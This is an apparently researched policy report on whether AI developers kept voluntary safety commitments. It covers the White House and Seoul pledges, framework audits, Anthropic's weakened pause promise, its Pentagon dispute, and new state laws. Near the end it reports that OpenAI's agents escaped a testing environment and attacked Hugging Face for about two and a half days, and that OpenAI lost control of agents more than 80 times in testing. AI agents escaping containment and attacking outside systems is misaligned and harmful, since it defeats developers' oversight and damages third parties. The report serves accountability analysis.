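Every company published its model's capabilities, which also helps sell the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with governments, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. All 16 companies met the indicator on joining a forum for sharing safety practices, because all belonged to a consortium run by the institute.

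Vague promises, such as the one to protect children, were hard to score. Meta earned the point for that promise by partnering with two child protection organisations. The researchers noted that end-to-end encryption prevents Meta from detecting some child abuse material on its platforms, but they gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Ranking Digital Rights counted the same encryption as an improvement.

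Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people guessing yes or no at random would agree on about 50 per cent, so many of the answers depended on judgment. The team published a reason and a source for every score, so companies and critics can dispute individual scores.

### What the White House audit cannot show

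The researchers scored the companies once, after they had signed. A company that was already red-teaming its models in June 2023 got the same point as one that started because of its promise. The audit therefore measures compliance but can't show whether the commitments caused any of it. Applying the same 30 questions to what the companies had published before July 2023, and to developers that never signed, would give a rough estimate of the commitments' effect.

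Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better, which is plausible because the White House began with prominent developers.

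The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, did better still. They took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. Membership could earn a company two of the 30 points, because the Forum is a channel for sharing information about risks, and this accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap. The Forum may also have helped its members improve, since it publishes technical guidance, some of it intended to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month that they signed the commitments at the White House, and a company willing to do both was probably already paying more attention to safety than one that did neither.

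The researchers counted a lack of published information as failure, so a low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. A high score is also open to doubt, because the researchers could not visit a company to check whether its insider threat programme existed beyond the document describing it.

### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to audit, because it has a deadline and auditors can check whether the document exists. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done much of the counting of these frameworks. It is therefore tracking the adoption of a kind of policy that it proposed itself in 2023.

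Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. By August 2024, METR was comparing three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve. The other nine came from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI, whose policy was a draft.

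The other eight signatories had not met the promise. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing AI rules without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. In total, 12 of the 20 signatories (60 per cent) had met the promise, including ten of the original 16 (63 per cent).

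The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, applied a stricter standard. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that most of the 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Both had published something, but the commitments also specify what a framework should contain.

The timing suggests that the deadline had an effect. Nine companies published frameworks between August 2024 and March 2025, but METR's list still had the same twelve companies in December 2025, with the same six missing. If companies had been adopting frameworks at their own pace, some would probably have published after the summit too. The European Union's AI Act, which had already been adopted and covers the most capable models, gave the same companies another reason to write down their procedures, but it does not explain why new frameworks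 stopped appearing in March.

The deadline had no such effect on Mistral and Z.ai, which missed it. By June 2026, sixteen months later, they still had no framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The index gave Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks, the same as Alibaba, and Mistral an F, the same as DeepSeek. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek signed in Seoul.

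### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks rest on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company takes a certain precaution if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches when it can give a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards have to be in place while OpenAI is still developing the model.

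The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which frameworks contain each element. Comparing those lists with all 20 signatories shows more clearly how far the companies kept the promise they made in Seoul.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 45% |
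| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
| Thresholds and both halting conditions | 6 | 30% |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 35% |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 55% |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | 60% |

Only six signatories had documents that covered the central Seoul promise, to set thresholds and neither develop nor deploy a model that exceeds them. They were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Even this standard is lenient, because METR records whether an element is present, however weakly the company words it. For example, METR counts xAI as having thresholds because of a document about metrics that xAI "may utilize".

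Cohere, Meta and Nvidia had scored zero on model weight security in the audit of the White House commitments, but their frameworks all cover it. They may have improved their security during 2025, or the frameworks may only state what they intend to do. The Seoul commitments asked for such statements, which are easier to produce than evidence of what a company has done.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the wording of the same twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

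Stelling and her colleagues then calculated that a company matching the best mark any company had earned on each criterion would score 54 per cent. That is three times the median, and reaching it would require only practices that companies had already put in writing. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The combined best practices scored 75 per cent there, and the median was 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive officer responsible for risk.

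No company in Seoul agreed to manage risk as a nuclear plant does, so these scores do not measure broken promises. But some of the gaps are relevant to the Seoul text. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often depended on undefined words such as "severe". Companies also used phrases like "may consider" about major steps such as pausing development, so an outsider cannot tell in advance what a company will do, or afterwards whether it did what it had promised. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for companies' own risk management than for holding companies to account.

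Legislators have started to rely on the documents anyway. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating their own framework, which gives companies a reason to write their rules loosely.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's assessment covers more than safety frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, whistleblower protection and military use. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, where a C is 2.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta scored 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

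Only one of the 37 indicators records whether a company signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. The grades otherwise reflect the reviewers' views of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it made and still get a C. But the reviewers did criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause if a model became too dangerous.

Repeated grading shows whether companies fix the faults that auditors point out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited xAI with setting numerical thresholds but noted that its framework did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one. Seven months later the reviewers made the same complaint, and xAI's overall grade had fallen from a D to an F. Meta, whose framework now describes its threats in more detail, rose from a D to a D+.

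The grades are less precise than they look, because each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and the Future of Life Institute publishes only the averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the panel includes prominent researchers with strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which releases its model weights openly so that customers can add their own safety controls, told Axios that the method penalises companies that do this. The objection is fair for some of the indicators, but Mistral also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and releasing its weights openly does not prevent it from writing one.

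The index is also not fully independent of the study by Stelling and colleagues. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers decide the grades. The index and the study both find that thresholds are vague and oversight is weak, but those findings rest partly on the same evidence.

The index and the White House audit differ on OpenAI because they covered different questions. In the White House audit, OpenAI received the point for sharing information with government because of its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked companies about reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Both findings can be accurate, since a company can let a government agency test its models and still have no rule requiring it to report serious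 incidents to that agency.

### Who checks, against what text, and with what access

These audits resemble the work of UN experts and human rights benchmarks in some respects, but the texts and the access differ.

| Who checks | Against what | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| White House audit | Promises the companies signed, divided into 30 indicators | Public documents |
| METR | Elements that the published frameworks have in common | Published frameworks |
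| Stelling and colleagues | Risk management in other industries | Published frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute | Its own 37 indicators | Public documents, press reports, companies' survey answers |
| Ranking Digital Rights | Its own indicators, based partly on the Guiding Principles | Public documents |
| Special Rapporteurs | Human rights standards the companies never signed | Allegations, and the company's reply if it sends one |
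| Oversight Board | Its own recommendations to Meta | Public documents and data from Meta |

The companies had signed the White House promises, but this helped the auditors less than it might have, because the wording was so loose that they had to supply most of the precision themselves. The Seoul deadline was worded exactly, so nobody disputes whether Mistral has published a framework.

The Oversight Board has much better access to evidence than the other auditors, because it can insist on proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its index lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's own survey answer, which would be a claim without proof under the Oversight Board's rules.

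Developers invite some outsiders to test their models before release. The companies choose these testers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay theirs. Testers may also get access late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time.

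## How AI commitments fared under commercial and government pressure

The audits mostly scored promises that were easy for companies to keep, such as publishing a document or joining a forum. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep commitments that could hurt its business much more. Keeping its promise to pause development might have put it behind its rivals, and it withdrew that promise. It kept two limits on military use, although this led the Pentagon to stop using its models.

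### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to stronger defences against misuse and theft once a model reached a set capability. The original 2023 policy stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2, published as *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

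Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
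|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of dangerous models until safeguards make the risk acceptable | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI development | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
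| Reporting | Key materials on testing and deployment | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so the update weakened only its promises about future models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that those promises had been loosening for some time. In 2023 a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. It reasoned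 that few employees could steal a model, and that users who tricked a model into ignoring its safeguards posed a greater danger.

Anthropic's main argument for the 2026 change was that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had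 reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

Anthropic acknowledged that it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. The less demanding parts of the policy had worked better. By Anthropic's account, the policy pushed it to build systems that block requests for help with biological weapons, at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the safeguards and the rivals' frameworks do exist.

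Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on conditions that will rarely hold. They apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic must also have either clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor close to building one has contained the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei has since written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and one close competitor that has not contained the risk is enough to make the other condition fail.

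### The critics and the six-week delay

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not follow. They also welcomed the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they thought something was lost, because a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the reports.

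Others were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, joined scientists, lawyers and technology executives in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy with a long explanation. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include Max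 Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. Another, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI. The signatories all distrusted the company, but their aims were so different that they probably would not have agreed on what it should have promised instead.

Anthropic kept revising the policy. Its list of versions shows three more by 26 May, making four in just over three months. To check whether the company kept its commitments, an auditor first has to establish which version applied at the time.

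Nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

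If Amodei's account is right, a company can pause without having promised to. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and nobody outside the company could have required the delay or can require another. According to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Anthropic was winning the AI race by September, so the six-week delay hurt it less than it would have hurt a company trying to catch up.

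### The same exception at other companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their promises depend on their rivals before Anthropic did. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of the safeguards depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

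If each company may match its least careful competitor, one release without safeguards can free the others from their promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say Meta has also weakened its promise to pause. xAI had promised less from the start. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing its draft framework and published a final version that August.

Companies have also reversed their positions on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Meta among the other developers that once banned military applications and gradually changed their positions. The limits Anthropic defended in 2026 were therefore narrower than its original ban.

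### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop these limits. In February 2026 the Trump administration called the company a danger to national security and designated it a supply-chain risk.

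The government usually applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile states (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Losing these contractors as customers could matter more to Anthropic than losing its Pentagon contract, because many large companies do some work for the Pentagon.

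The department had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

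Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer that states limits on how the military may use its model, and has the technical ability to build them in, gives the Pentagon grounds to treat it as a security risk, while a developer that sets no limits avoids this. The US sanctions on Francesca Albanese create a similar risk for people who write critical letters to companies.

Anthropic lost defence business by keeping its limits, but keeping them may also have helped it attract customers and recruits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Nobody has published figures showing whether customers and recruits made up for the lost business.

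On 29 September, four days after the ruling, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord creates no binding rules, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms partly as "police yourselves". The administration welcomed these promises about how companies run themselves in the same year that it punished a company for a promise that restricted the government.

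### Which promises became duties

The voluntary frameworks have influenced legislation much as the Guiding Principles influenced due diligence laws. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules on AI. Anthropic says the same and counts this influence among its policy's successes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. New York's law, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Under both laws, however, each company still decides what to promise in its framework.

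California's attorney general can now sue a company that breaks its published framework, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.5 per cent of the value of the Pentagon contract that Anthropic put at risk by keeping a promise. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Anthropic has further limited the law's reach by writing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Breaking a promise in that policy would probably violate SB 53 only if the promise also appeared in the framework, or if the company had made a misleading public statement about its safety practices.

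The European Union went further on requiring developers to pause. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. By signing the code, Anthropic accepted a version of the promise to pause seven months before it removed its own promise. The developer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them to a regulator that can impose fines.

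Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had accepted the White House and Seoul commitments, which no regulator could enforce, but a regulator would use the code. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### California's case against OpenAI

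California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It has also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

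The case relies partly on OpenAI's statements about itself. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes the state as accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. But the complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to every kind of business, and not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI deceived and endangered people, not that a voluntary commitment binds a company like a contract.

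If a court accepts that argument, a company's safety statements could become evidence against it even where no AI statute applies. Companies could reduce that risk by saying less, and their lawyers may advise it. SB 53 only partly prevents this, because a developer can word its mandatory framework so vaguely that nothing clearly contradicts it. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the investigation began after the attack, so a serious incident led to the case, rather than a routine check of OpenAI's promises.

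### Slowing down together

Anthropic dropped its pause because others would not pause too, an objection that a joint slowdown would remove. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September Amodei (2026) adopted the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI as reasons to slow down. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and talks with governments such as China's. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could take alone.

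Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a pact to train models more slowly could violate that rule even if its purpose were safety. Within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the suit may well fail. But it gives companies a reason to avoid even public promises to slow down if the others do.

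A law that applied to every developer would avoid both difficulties, because no company would fall behind by obeying it or need to make a deal with its competitors. In November Amodei outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast developers could use new models to build their successors, and pace the development of the most advanced models. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he argues that complying with them should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

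The *MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic's lobbying self-serving, and the company does have an interest in these rules. It already follows some of them, and a speed limit would help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. That is a reason to examine the details, but it does not make the rules bad. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day period as an experiment.
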